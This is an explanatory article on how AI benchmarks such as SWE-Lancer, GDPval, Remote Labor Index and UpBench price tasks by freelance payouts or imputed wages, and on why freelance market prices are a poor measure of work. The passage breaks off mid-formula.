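# Pricing AI evaluation tasks by freelance payouts and professional wages

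## What it means to put a price on a task

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring a model's work on them. The score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model succeeds. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups also gave each task a dollar value, so that they could add up the worth of the completed tasks as well as count them. Some groups used the amount a client had paid a freelancer for the job. Others estimated how many hours a professional would need and multiplied that by a wage.

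Three of these task sets come up often. *SWE-Lancer* (2025) contains about 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, with the amount the client paid for each. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, from animation to architecture, with the time and cost reported by the professionals who did them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that experts from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work, and prices each task from estimated hours and the occupation's median wage.

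### Why evaluators want dollars

Part of the motive for pricing tasks is dissatisfaction with exams. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, argued that academic tests and coding contests fall short of the work people do every day. But realistic tasks vary in size much more than exam questions do. GDPval's tasks take from 15 minutes to 605 hours, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work. A model that completes only the shortest task gets the same pass rate as one that completes only the longest.

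Weighting tasks by price can change how models rank. In the first Remote Labor Index results, from October 2025, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but the projects Sonnet 4.5 completed were worth $1,280 and Grok 4's were worth $858. GPT-5 completed fewer projects (1.7%) than Grok 4, but they were worth more, at $1,180. This reversal is weak evidence about which model is better, because 2.1% of the 240 projects is five projects and 1.7% is four.

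Weighting tasks by working hours alone would account for differences in their size. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 100 office tasks both a measured human working time and an estimated price. GLM-5.2 had the highest average score of the AI models tested. Weighting tasks by price put Qwen3.7-Plus first, but so did weighting them by hours, so the change in ranking did not depend on using prices.

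What dollars add is a unit that reaches across occupations. An hour is an hour whether a lawyer or an order clerk works it, but employers do not pay the two the same, and a price carries that difference into the score. Dollars also allow a comparison with the model's own bill. The average task in OmegaUse-OfficeVal has an estimated price of $6.86, and Qwen3.7-Plus spent about $0.22 per task. (The two sums do not buy the same thing: the model scored 17.51 on the authors' scale and the best human submissions 27.79.)

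### Five quantities that a price can stand for

Suppose the booking form on a café's website drops every reservation made from a phone, and the owner hires a freelancer to fix it. At least five different numbers describe this job:

1. Hours of effort. The freelancer needs three hours.
2. Difficulty, meaning how likely a given worker or model is to fail. Of ten freelancers with her experience, two would never find the fault. Some AI model might miss it in seven attempts out of ten.
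3. The worker's minimum acceptable price, which economists call a reservation price. Hers is $90, because she could earn $30 an hour on other work.
4. The price paid. They agree on $150.
5. The value to the client. The owner expects the broken form to cost him $600 in lost profit.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If the tourist season starts early, the repair is worth more to the owner but is no harder to do. If the freelancer loses her other work, the minimum she will accept falls. Retyping a paper menu for three hours takes as much effort as the repair, with almost no risk of failure. Most people who try may be unable to fix a fault that a specialist fixes in twenty minutes.

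People most often confuse effort with difficulty. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labor market in which AI agents trade contracts, has a pricing rule that separates them. The rule takes the cost of the tokens (the units of text for which AI providers bill) that a baseline model uses on a task, multiplies it by five, and divides by the share of attempts that succeed. If two tasks each cost ten cents to attempt, and the baseline always solves the first but solves the second only a quarter of the time, the first has a price of $0.50 and the second $2.00. The simulation assumes this premium for difficulty, and it would take data on human clients to find out whether they pay one.

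Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts give the hours for each GDPval task and separately rate its difficulty from 1 to 5. They calculated the dollar value from the hours and the wage, without using the difficulty rating. A task that most professionals would do badly therefore has the same value as a routine one of equal length in the same occupation.

### Where a voluntary sale puts the price

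The freelancer will not work for less than $90 and the owner will not pay more than $600, so any price they both accept lies in between. With *c* for the worker's minimum, *p* for the price and *v* for the client's value:

*c* ≤ *p* ≤ *v*

At $150, the freelancer gets $60 more than her $90 minimum, and the owner keeps $450 of the $600 benefit. The price would equal $90 or $600 only if one side captured the entire gain, so it generally equals neither. The record of the sale contains a job description and the $150 price, so someone who reads it later can't recover the other two figures.

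The price within the range depends on each side's alternatives and bargaining skill. Suppose a second competent freelancer offers to fix the form for $120. The owner has no reason to pay the first one more than that, though the repair is still worth $600 to him. When many freelancers compete, prices can be far below what the work is worth to buyers, so a low payout is weak evidence that a job matters little.

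Across a set of jobs that clients really bought, the total payout is likewise at least the minimum the workers would have accepted and at most what the clients expected to gain. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a reference page from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark's projects as work "valued at more than $140,000". That figure is a sum of reported costs. Nobody asked the clients what the projects were worth to them, and that amount could be several times higher.

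The two limits apply to what each side expected when they agreed on the price, and either side can be wrong. Many freelance jobs are fixed-price, meaning the client pays one agreed sum for the deliverable however many hours it takes. If the fault in the booking form turns out to need eight hours, the freelancer has done $240 worth of work by her own reckoning and still receives $150. The owner may discover that his customers prefer to telephone, which would make the repair worth less to him than he expected.

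A benchmark total in dollars does not measure profit or savings. In *Work Agents*, a survey of AI agents that carry out digital work, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) group price-weighted scores with scores weighted by hours or by the importance of each requirement, and treat them all as measures of performance rather than economic return. They also ask benchmark builders to state where the weights came from. This matters because the sources can be very different.

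### Observed payouts and imputed prices

An observed payout is the money a client actually paid a worker for a finished job. It is useful as a price because the client and the worker agreed on it, and both had something to lose. However, payouts exist only for work that people buy by the piece. A hospital does not pay a nurse separately for each care plan, and a salaried accountant does not invoice an employer for an afternoon's work.

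An imputed price fills the gap by calculation:

imputed price = estimated hours × reference wage

The reference wage is whatever hourly rate the evaluator chose to convert hours into dollars. Because the resulting price doesn't come from a transaction, it need not satisfy the inequality above. At a reference wage of $60 an hour, the café repair has an imputed price of $180, which is within the range where a sale was possible. At $25 an hour, the imputed price is $75, which the freelancer would have turned down.

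Because the price is the estimated hours multiplied by an hourly wage, any error in the hours causes a proportional error in the price. An expert who overestimates the hours by a factor of two also doubles the price. When every task in an occupation gets the same wage, as in GDPval, ranking that occupation's tasks by price gives the same order as ranking them by hours. Prices add information only when comparing tasks from different occupations, and all they add is the ratio of the two wages.

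In practice the two routes are hard to separate. The Remote Labor Index accepts either the sum a freelancer earned or what the professional considers a fair price for recreating the work. Zhou and colleagues had explicit price signals for about 20% of their tasks, from practitioners who had outsourced similar ones on online platforms. For the rest, three experts each guessed a price from the occupation, the complexity of the task and typical pay, and the team averaged the guesses after discarding any clear outlier. The experts didn't multiply hours by a wage, but no client paid the resulting sums, so these prices have the same standing as imputed ones. Zhou and colleagues define the whole measure as an estimated market price but describe the practitioners' figures as reflecting perceived importance or willingness to pay. Market price and willingness to pay are separate items on the list of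 five, and a buyer's willingness to pay is normally the larger.

The choice of pricing route and wage also limits how well dollars work as a common unit. Dividing the average price by the average hours in each set gives about $45 an hour for GDPval, $22 for the Remote Labor Index and $3 for OmegaUse-OfficeVal. GDPval uses median American wages, while the Remote Labor Index figure comes mostly from freelance work. OmegaUse-OfficeVal prices junior office tasks in Chinese yuan and converts the amounts to dollars. A dollar of completed work there represents roughly fifteen times as much human labor as a dollar in GDPval. Dollar totals may be useful within one set, but comparing them across sets makes little sense without the hours beside them.

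### Stopping at hours

An evaluator can also decline to use money. A time anchor is the time a skilled human needs for a task, used as the measure of the task's size. The best-known example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals attempt most of a set of about 170 tasks, over 800 attempts in all, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

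probability of success = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. So when *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, and *h* is called the model's 50% time horizon. It is measured in minutes or hours and doesn't involve wages, exchange rates or bargaining.

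A time anchor has its own soft spots. One is the question of whose time to use. When Kwa and colleagues tested some fixes to their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Either group's hours could go into the record as skilled human time, and the same fix would then count as a short task or a long one. (An imputed price inherits this problem in full, and adds the choice of wage on top.)

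Evaluators also sometimes estimate how long a task takes instead of timing it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, had two annotators each give a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. It used the midpoint of each range and, where the two disagreed, the geometric mean of the midpoints. These rough estimates still separated easier tasks from harder ones on average. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks estimated at under 45 minutes and none of those estimated at 163 minutes or more.

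Kwa and colleagues warn that tasks of equal human length vary widely in how hard they are for models, so hours are not a reliable measure of difficulty. An hour of careful copying and an hour of debugging count as the same length, and they would also have the same imputed price if the same occupation did both. Converting hours to dollars therefore doesn't fix the problem.

An evaluator who wants to price tasks in dollars makes a series of decisions, each of which constrains the next. They first decide where to find a price and, if there is none, how to estimate the hours and which wage to apply. Once every task has a price, they can test whether price tracks difficulty and check which jobs the set includes and which it leaves out. They then choose weights for the score and, finally, decide what the total means.

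## How prices are set in online freelance markets

The café owner and the freelancer agreed on $150, between her $90 minimum and his $600 benefit. On an online platform, two strangers agree on a price through a series of steps, several of which leave a dollar amount in the records. These amounts differ, and much of what affects them is unrelated to how long the job takes.

### From posting to payment

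Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, describe how hiring works on a large platform for remote work. A client posts a job with the type of work, the skills required and the expected duration. Freelancers find the posting by searching the site or through email alerts, and the client can also browse profiles and invite people to apply. Each applicant submits a bid, the price they would charge for the work. The client may interview a few applicants, then hires one or nobody. If the client hires someone, payment goes through the platform, and both sides then rate each other.

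Contracts are either hourly or fixed-price. Under an hourly contract, the worker bills for time, the client monitors the work through the platform's software, and the platform guarantees payment for the hours billed. Under a fixed-price contract, the client owes the agreed sum only once the worker successfully completes the project. Hourly contracts accounted for over 80% of workers' earnings in Stanton and Thomas's data, which cover January 2008 to June 2010.

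Beginners more often start with a fixed price. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, found that 74% of data entry workers on a leading platform had a fixed-price contract for their first job. On that platform, the client posts a budget, and each applicant pays a small fee to apply and enters a bid that rivals cannot see. Applicants can bid above or below the budget, but few do. Among 2,332 applications for data entry jobs, 15% were below the budget, 3% were above it, and the rest matched it. The price for this kind of work is therefore mostly the budget the client first posts.

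Negotiation changes prices little after the first bid. Ahmed and colleagues note that it is possible but rare. Stanton and Thomas checked data on their platform's servers and found that hourly rates changed very little between the first bid and the start of work, though they did not keep the raw data.

A guessed price also reflects the habits of the person who sets it, such as rounding. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that wages cluster at round numbers, both in online labor markets and elsewhere. Their tests suggested that this happens more because employers set wages imprecisely than because of a bias in how workers read numbers. Part of the gap between a $100 job and a $150 job may therefore be due to rounding.

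The contract price can still differ from the final payout. Clients often split a longer fixed-price job into milestones, each with its own payment, and they may ask for revisions or pay for additional work. Suppose the café owner posts his repair with a budget of $200 and hires the freelancer who bids $150. He pays $50 when she finds the fault and $100 when she fixes it. He then asks her to add a confirmation email for $40, and the platform keeps 10% of everything he pays. A dataset could record any of these amounts as the price:

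| Where the dataset takes the price | Amount | What the figure contains |
|---|---|---|
| Posted budget | $200 | The client's guess before anyone has bid |
| Winning bid, or contract price | $150 | The sum both sides accepted for the original job |
| One milestone | $50 | Part of the job |
| Total the client paid | $190 | The original job and the added work |
| Total the worker received | $171 | The same, less the platform's fee |

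Matching the $190 to the original job description would overstate the price of the repair by more than a quarter. For an hourly contract, the most visible figure is a rate, so the record gives a price for the job only if it also includes the hours billed.

The example uses the 10% fee that Stanton and Thomas report for the platform they studied, which came to $1.14 an hour at the average bid. A fee that takes the same percentage of every job changes the total but not the ranking of jobs. Charges can also change how buyers and freelancers behave. In a simulation described in VoxEU's *The value of online gig economy platforms*, a 10% tax on buyers led to higher bids, fewer hires and fewer job postings.

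None of the amounts in the table include application fees. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that 200 applications cost a novice about $290, or roughly $1.45 each. A freelancer who wins one job in twenty applications therefore spends about $29 on fees per job won, plus the time to write twenty cover letters.

Many posted budgets never lead to a payment. In Stanton and Thomas's data, clients posted about 5,600 hourly jobs a month and hired about 1,100 workers. Agreed prices can also go unpaid. In *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, Jørgensen analyzed 785,326 small projects from vWorker, a marketplace for software work where clients did not have to pay for work too poor to accept. About 14% of the projects failed, meaning that the client rated them 3 or less out of 10 or the two sides cancelled after arbitration. Some clients then restarted the project with another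 provider, so one piece of work could have several agreed prices.

### First jobs and reputation

Freelancers with no work history have trouble getting the first job they need to build one. Charging less at the start might help. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by sending 2,812 applications to 703 data entry and virtual assistant jobs. They created four freelancer profiles in Pakistan, two with no completed jobs and two with identical records of completed work, and applied to every job with all four. Within each pair, one randomly chosen profile bid the full budget and the other bid 80% of it.

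The discount raised the novices' callback rate, the share of applications that led the client to ask for information or make an offer. The rate was 3.4% when novices asked for the full budget and 5.3% when they asked for 80% of it. This 54% increase brought them level with experienced applicants who asked for the full budget. When experienced applicants offered the same discount, their rate rose from 5.3% to 6.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A client who received a discounted bid from a novice and a full-budget bid from an experienced applicant would therefore see two prices for the same job, 20% apart, and have similar odds of replying to either. The price difference would reflect the applicants' records rather than the task.

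Few beginners make use of this. When Ahmed and colleagues hired 481 novices for a trial task, 44% agreed that a client may take a new freelancer's low price as a sign of poor work. The researchers later told the same people about a better-paid job. Only 5.5% of those who were told nothing more bid below its budget, compared with 20.5% of those who were told that the client would not judge quality by the bid. In payout records for simple fixed-price work, reputation therefore probably affects who gets hired more than it affects the price.

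Offering the discount can still be worthwhile. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that a novice who always bids 20% low would earn $596 after fees in the first year, against $297 for one who never does, on the optimistic assumption that every callback leads to a job. Such a worker accepts a low payout because the review is part of her reward. Clients can exploit the same motive. In Jørgensen's *How to Get a Low Price on Your Next Software Development Project*, over-optimistic bids are associated with clients who hint at attractive future work or state unrealistic price expectations.

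A good profile affects demand more among hourly workers. Stanton and Thomas combined applicants' characteristics into an index and estimated that a one-standard-deviation change in the index affects demand for a worker as much as a 38% change in the wage. Clients in their data chose an applicant from the cheapest tenth of bids only slightly more often than random choice would predict.

### Buyer power on task platforms

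In a fully competitive market, an employer who paid slightly below the going rate would find no workers. An employer who can cut pay and keep most of its workers has monopsony power. Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage change in the number of willing workers when pay changes by 1%. The lower the elasticity, the more power the employer has.

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much the supply of workers responds to pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where buyers post very short tasks at prices they set themselves. Some tasks take less than a minute and pay as little as one cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' account of the research. The researchers used machine learning on a large set of the site's task listings to compare tasks that were alike except in pay. They also reanalyzed five experiments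 that had randomized pay. Both methods gave elasticities of around 0.1, which means that a buyer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers.

In the textbook model of monopsony, a buyer who fully uses their market power pays the worker a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of what the last unit of work is worth, where ε is the elasticity of labor supply to that buyer. With ε at 0.1, the fraction is one eleventh, or about nine cents on the dollar. Real buyers may not push pay this low, but the model shows how far a payout can fall below the value of the work.

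Workers on freelance platforms name their own price. Stanton and Thomas studied 170,556 hourly job postings on one platform, with more than 4.4 million applications. They inferred from clients' choices how strongly demand reacts to a higher bid, and used that to estimate each worker's costs. The average bid was $11.43 an hour, and the average markup over cost was 28%. They also surveyed 113 workers on the platform in 2023, who reported markups of 23% to 38%, depending on how the question was asked.

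Workers could charge a markup even though the average job attracted 26 applicants. Stanton and Thomas explain this partly by clients' limited patience. The average client considered only 18 applicants and was most likely to consider early ones, so someone who applied quickly had fewer real rivals. The same worker bid about 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten, so the price bid for identical work depended slightly on when the worker saw the posting.

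These estimates also give the sizes of the gaps in *c* ≤ *p* ≤ *v* for this market. For each hour worked, the hired worker received $1.97 more than the minimum they would have accepted, and the client gained $2.27 beyond the price. The client's gain is relative to not hiring on the platform, which might mean doing the work in-house or finding someone locally, so the finished work itself may have been worth far more.

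Urgency should also raise prices, although the evidence is mostly indirect. In *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) model a task as worth something to its buyer only if a worker completes it before a deadline. A buyer in a hurry can offer more to fill tasks faster, and in slides on the study, Dube (2018) describes how the team used this response to measure buyer power. If an elasticity of 0.1 held over a wide range of pay, a buyer who wanted workers to arrive 10% faster would have to pay about 2.6 times as much. On a freelance platform, a client who can't wait also has fewer bids to compare, so there is less competition to hold the price down.

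### The worker's country

Freelancers around the world can apply for the same remote job, but their pay varies with where they live. In *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues (2023) used data from a large job platform and found that the worker's country accounted for almost a third of the variance in remote wages. Indian workers earned on average a third of what American workers did, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, and wages rose with the income per person of the worker's location.

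Brinatti and colleagues found that the pattern was not explained by workers' observable characteristics, their occupations or their employers' locations. Workers in richer countries may still have better skills that their profiles don't show, which could explain part of it. But the researchers also tracked individual workers' wages over time, and the results indicated that remote wages partly depend on conditions in the worker's local labor market.

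Exchange rates affect bids in the same way. When the dollar rises against a worker's local currency, jobs that pay in dollars become more attractive relative to local work, so the worker can bid lower. Stanton and Thomas used these currency movements to estimate how clients respond to price, because a change in the rupee's value affects bids but not the jobs themselves. In their 2023 survey, 82% of workers from countries that don't use the dollar said its value affected their bids.

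The effect on payout data could be large. In Stanton and Thomas's data, 42% of the workers lived in India or the Philippines, and 89% of transactions crossed a border. Two identical jobs can have prices that differ by a factor of three because one client hired in Ohio and the other in Kerala. (An evaluator who imputes prices meets the same gap as a choice of wage rate.)

### Overruns and the winner's curse

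Nobody knows for certain how long a job will take. If it takes longer than expected, the client pays for the extra hours under an hourly contract, but the worker does them unpaid under a fixed-price contract, as in the café repair that needed eight hours and still paid $150.

A sensible bidder includes the risk of an overrun in a fixed price. Suppose a repair has an 80% chance of taking 10 hours and a 20% chance of taking 30, and the freelancer wants at least $30 an hour. The job will probably take $300 worth of her time, but the average is 14 hours, so she has to bid at least $420 to average $30 an hour over many such jobs. If she dislikes risk, she will ask for more. At $420, she earns $42 an hour when the repair goes smoothly and $14 when it doesn't. The payout is therefore a poor guide to the hours worked in either case, and $120 of it is in effect insurance that the client bought against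 an overrun.

In software projects, a fixed price shifts only part of the risk of an overrun to the provider. Jørgensen points out that clients can seldom specify everything they want, especially quality and ease of use, so the product stays partly undefined even when the price is fixed. A provider who is losing money can save hours by delivering something worse. The client then bears part of the overrun, although the payout stays the same.

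Competition between bidders adds a systematic error. Suppose ten freelancers estimate the same job and are right on average, although each of them is somewhat wrong. A client who prefers low bids will tend to hire one who underestimated the work. Economists call this the winner's curse. Jørgensen, who examined the problem in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, gives a formula for how far the chosen bidder will overrun:

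expected overrun = (1 − ρ · *s*ₐ / *s*ₑ) · (1 − *w*)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, *s*ₐ and *s*ₑ are the standard deviations of actual and estimated effort, and *w* is the chosen bidder's estimate divided by the average estimate. The formula assumes that both kinds of effort are normally distributed.

In Jørgensen's example, the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual effort, and the client picks someone who estimated half the average. The expected overrun is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5), or 35% of the average estimate. If the average estimate is 100 hours, the winner's is 50. She may really be faster than the others, and on these assumptions she should need 85 hours where the average bidder needs 100. She would still overrun by 35 hours, which is 70% of her own estimate.

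Clients on vWorker usually didn't choose the lowest bid. Jørgensen analyzed 111,487 projects worth at least $100 with two or more bidders, and clients chose the lowest bid in only 24% of them. If they had always chosen it, payouts would be far too low for the hours involved. The median client paid 6% less than the average bid. A quarter paid at least 34% less, and another quarter paid at least 11% more. So the winner's curse probably lowers a sizeable minority of payouts by a lot and has little effect on many others.

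Among providers with similar track records, choosing a bid 25% below the average went with 9% higher odds of failure, an increase from this group's overall failure rate of 28% to about 30%. The data are observational, and clients who choose low bids might also be worse at managing projects. The result hardly changed when Jørgensen added each client's history of failures to the analysis, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

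A low bid doesn't reliably indicate skill. On vWorker, bids did not correlate with providers' ratings or failure rates. *An empirical study of software project bidding* (Jørgensen and Carelius, 2004) followed 35 companies competing for one contract and found that the lower bids came from companies with less experience of similar projects. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) had 104 professional developers estimate programming tasks and then tested their skill. The least skilled gave the lowest and most over-optimistic estimates for the larger tasks. A job's price may be low because a capable person found the work easy or because the winning bidder didn't see what was hard about it.

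### Two jobs of twenty hours

Two shop owners each want their product catalog moved to new software, and each job takes 20 hours. Both offer a fixed price, and the platform charges no fee. The first owner hires Anna, an established freelancer in Chicago who could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, and pays her $900. The second hires Sana, who lives in Lahore, could earn $10 an hour elsewhere and has no reviews yet. Sana receives $160. The amounts are invented, but each difference has one of the causes described above:

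| Part of the price | Anna | Sana | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay for 20 hours | $600 | $200 | $400 | Local alternatives of $30 and $10 an hour |
| Allowance for overruns | $90 | $0 | $90 | Anna's client wrote a vague description, so she adds three hours |
| Markup | $110 | $30 | $80 | Anna was among the first to apply, Sana was the sixtieth |
| Rush payment | $100 | $0 | $100 | Anna's client needs the catalog by Monday |
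| First-job discount | $0 | −$30 | $30 | Sana gives up her markup to get a review |
| Estimating error | $0 | −$40 | $40 | Sana expects the job to take 16 hours |
| Payout | $900 | $160 | $740 | |

Anna earns $45 an hour and Sana earns $8. Sana chose to give up the $30 and would do so again, because the review should bring her more work. She lost the $40 by mistake, and that mistake may be why she won the job.

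Only $90 of the $740 difference between the two payouts comes from the jobs themselves, and that $90 was for the vague description. A dataset of the two postings and their payouts would make Anna's job look more than five times as large as Sana's. If the two owners had swapped freelancers, most of the extra cost would have fallen on the other catalog.

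## Taking task prices from marketplace records of software and other jobs

Anna's $900 and Sana's $160 are poor measures of the work in their two catalogs, but a client did pay each amount. Some evaluators think that is enough reason to build a benchmark from marketplace records. The job and its price already exist, so the remaining work is to turn the job into a task that a model can attempt and a grader can score.

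### From a job record to a priced task

The procedure has five steps, which the repair of the café's booking form can illustrate:

1. Obtain records of completed jobs. For the café, these are the posting, the contract and the payments.
2. Keep the jobs with a clear deliverable and one recorded price. The repair fails here if the owner paid in two milestones and then added $40 for a confirmation email. Suppose instead that he paid $150 once.
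3. Rebuild the starting state, meaning everything the freelancer had when she began. Here that is a copy of the website's code with the fault still in it.
4. Write a grading test. A program could open the form as a phone would, reserve a table and check that the reservation arrives.
5. Attach the payout. A model whose repair passes the test "earns" $150, and any other model earns nothing.

In *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a research team at Upwork applied a strict version of the rules in step 2 to the company's own records. The team kept only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, clear requirements and a verified payment. It left out hourly jobs because their scope and the quality of the result are ambiguous. The data have separate fields for the job, contract and milestone amounts, and keeping only single-milestone jobs avoids matching part of a payment to a whole job.

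Marketplace prices don't give the evaluator a record of hours worked. Upwork reports that the projects in its benchmark lasted from nine hours to more than 100 days, but those are calendar times, and a $50 job that stayed open for three months may have taken an afternoon of work. Fixed prices alone also don't show whether clients are paying for more labor or for better-paid labor. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis of Upwork data, found that fixed-price budgets were about 70% higher for AI-related jobs than for others, and still about 52% higher after adjusting for the kind of work and the month. In hourly work, AI-related jobs differed from others much more in the number of hours clients bought than in the hourly rate they offered.

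The payout in step 5 also has to be for the task that the model attempts. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) doesn't meet this requirement. Its tasks are new coding problems based on fixed-price job postings, each with a single objective that a program could grade and about as hard as an easy or medium practice problem. No client ever bought these tasks, and a model assigned each one a rounded market price. The median price is about $250, and the total is about $1.6 million, which is more than SWE-Lancer's total.

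### SWE-Lancer

Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published SWE-Lancer in February 2025. Its 1,488 tasks have a combined price of $1 million, and the most expensive is priced at $32,000. OpenAI has often reported results on a subset called Diamond, worth $500,800.

Inspect Evals, an open-source library of AI evaluations, has a separate implementation of *SWE-Lancer* with 463 tasks. All of them come from Upwork postings for the public code of Expensify, which makes expense-report software. Every price in that version therefore comes from one client, which removes some of the variation between buyers but also means that the total reflects how one company pays.

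One of the two kinds of task is coding. In these 198 tasks, the model receives a description of a fault or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before the freelancer's fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, a report on the safety testing of a model that searches the web, professional software engineers wrote the grading tests by hand, and each set of tests went through three independent reviews. The tests start the application in a browser and operate it as a user would, so a fix can pass even if its code is very different from the freelancer's. The model can't see the tests, but in the Inspect Evals version it can by default call a tool that takes three to four minutes to rebuild the application and run through it in a browser.

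In the 265 managerial tasks, the model selects the best of several proposals for fixing one issue, taken from the original discussion, and writes no code. It succeeds if it chooses the same proposal as the manager who hired for the job.

OpenAI describes the price of every task as the payout to the freelancer who completed it. This suits coding tasks, where the model attempts the work that the client bought. In a managerial task, the model chooses among proposals for a fix, but the price is still what the client paid the freelancer to write the fix. Nobody paid a manager that sum to choose it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* from April 2025 lists o1 as the highest earner on managerial tasks, with $137,125. This is the total price of the coding jobs for which o1 picked the right proposal. A model can also pick the right proposal by luck. If every task had five proposals, random guessing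 would earn a fifth of the money on average.

It is unclear whether SWE-Lancer counts some payouts twice. An issue with several proposals and a finished fix could supply both a coding task and a managerial task, and OpenAI does not state in either system card whether it used any issue for both. If it did, a fix that cost the client $1,000 would add $2,000 to the total, and the usual description of the benchmark as $1 million in real payouts would overstate what clients spent. Double counting would not change the pass rates within either kind of task. Anyone with the full dataset could check for it by comparing the issue numbers of the coding and managerial tasks.

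Combining the two kinds of earnings hides large differences between models. In the April 2025 results, o4-mini earned $56,375 on coding tasks in its run without web browsing, but no more than $14,250 on managerial tasks in any run. OpenAI says o4-mini earned little on managerial tasks because it often misidentified the cause of a bug and so chose the wrong proposal.

SWE-Lancer's early scores are now out of date. When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones and earned about $403,000, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks. Soon afterwards, the deep research models solved 46% to 49% of the coding tasks in OpenAI's tests. By late 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 79.9%, up from 66.3% for its predecessor, according to an OpenAI blog post reported by The Decoder. These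 figures are only roughly comparable because the dataset has changed since its release and OpenAI has changed how it runs its models.

### Upwork's benchmarks

Software suits this procedure because a program can check whether code works. Upwork's researchers applied it to jobs such as translation and bookkeeping, where a person has to read the result.

For *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, which Upwork presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Terzolo, Yi and colleagues selected fixed-price, single-milestone jobs that had ended with an accepted deliverable. An AI system, the Qualification Agent, then assessed whether each job was feasible. The team manually checked a subset of the jobs that passed and made sure it contained no personal information. The benchmark covers nine categories of work and 572 types of task, with average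 payouts of $35 to $250 per job. The first results cover only writing tasks.

In November 2025, Upwork published the Human+Agent Productivity Index, which tests AI agents on 322 simple jobs from eight categories, before and after the agents get feedback from a freelancer. Upwork says 90% of the jobs have budgets between $10 and $200. Those roughly 290 jobs are worth at most $58,000 in total, less than twice the price of SWE-Lancer's most expensive task.

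Yi and colleagues' UpBench paper appears to give the method behind the index. Both cover 322 jobs from the same eight categories and test the same three models. UpBench is less closely related to the earlier Terzolo benchmark, but all seven UpBench authors worked on both, and both take jobs from Upwork's records using the same contract filter. Yi and colleagues call the earlier benchmark the foundation for theirs but do not state whether it already included any of the 322 jobs. Agreement between the two benchmarks would therefore only weakly confirm either, even if they share no jobs.

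For UpBench, human experts took over the feasibility check. They asked whether a freelancer could complete the job from the posting and its attachments without substantial follow-up questions. Broken links, missing product names or the need to log in to a client's online shop counted against a job. An expert then wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 pass/fail criteria, each labeled critical, important, optional or pitfall (something to avoid).

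Yi and colleagues count a job as complete if the work meets every critical and important criterion, while Upwork's public page for the index requires the work to meet all the criteria. One sample job on that page is to design five screens for a booking app. Three of its eleven criteria are optional, including one for an editable source file. A design that lacked only this file would be complete under the paper's rule but incomplete under the public one.

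### What human feedback added

The models in the index were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all running in the same simple program. After a failed attempt, an expert freelancer marked each criterion and explained what was wrong, and the model tried again. Yi and colleagues report these completion rates:

| Model | First attempt | After feedback | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
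|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% |

Upwork's headline claim is that collaboration between humans and agents raised completion rates by up to 70%. This matches the relative gain for GPT-5, which started from the lowest rate. With feedback, GPT-5 completed about 14 more jobs in every 100 but still left about two thirds incomplete. These gains are calculated from unrounded rates.

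Some of this gain might have occurred without human feedback. A model that tries a failed job again will sometimes succeed by chance, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test second attempts without feedback. The feedback also followed the rubric that decided whether the next attempt passed, so it identified exactly which criteria the models had missed. A real client might have objected to something the rubric did not cover. On the other hand, not every failed job received a second attempt, so the overall rates may be somewhat too low.

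Feedback also costs money. Yi and colleagues calculate the expected net value of a method as *s* · *V* − *c*, where *s* is its success rate, *V* is the value of a successful result and *c* is the cost of using the method. A more expensive method is worth choosing when

*V* > (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) / (*s*ₕ − *s*ₗ)

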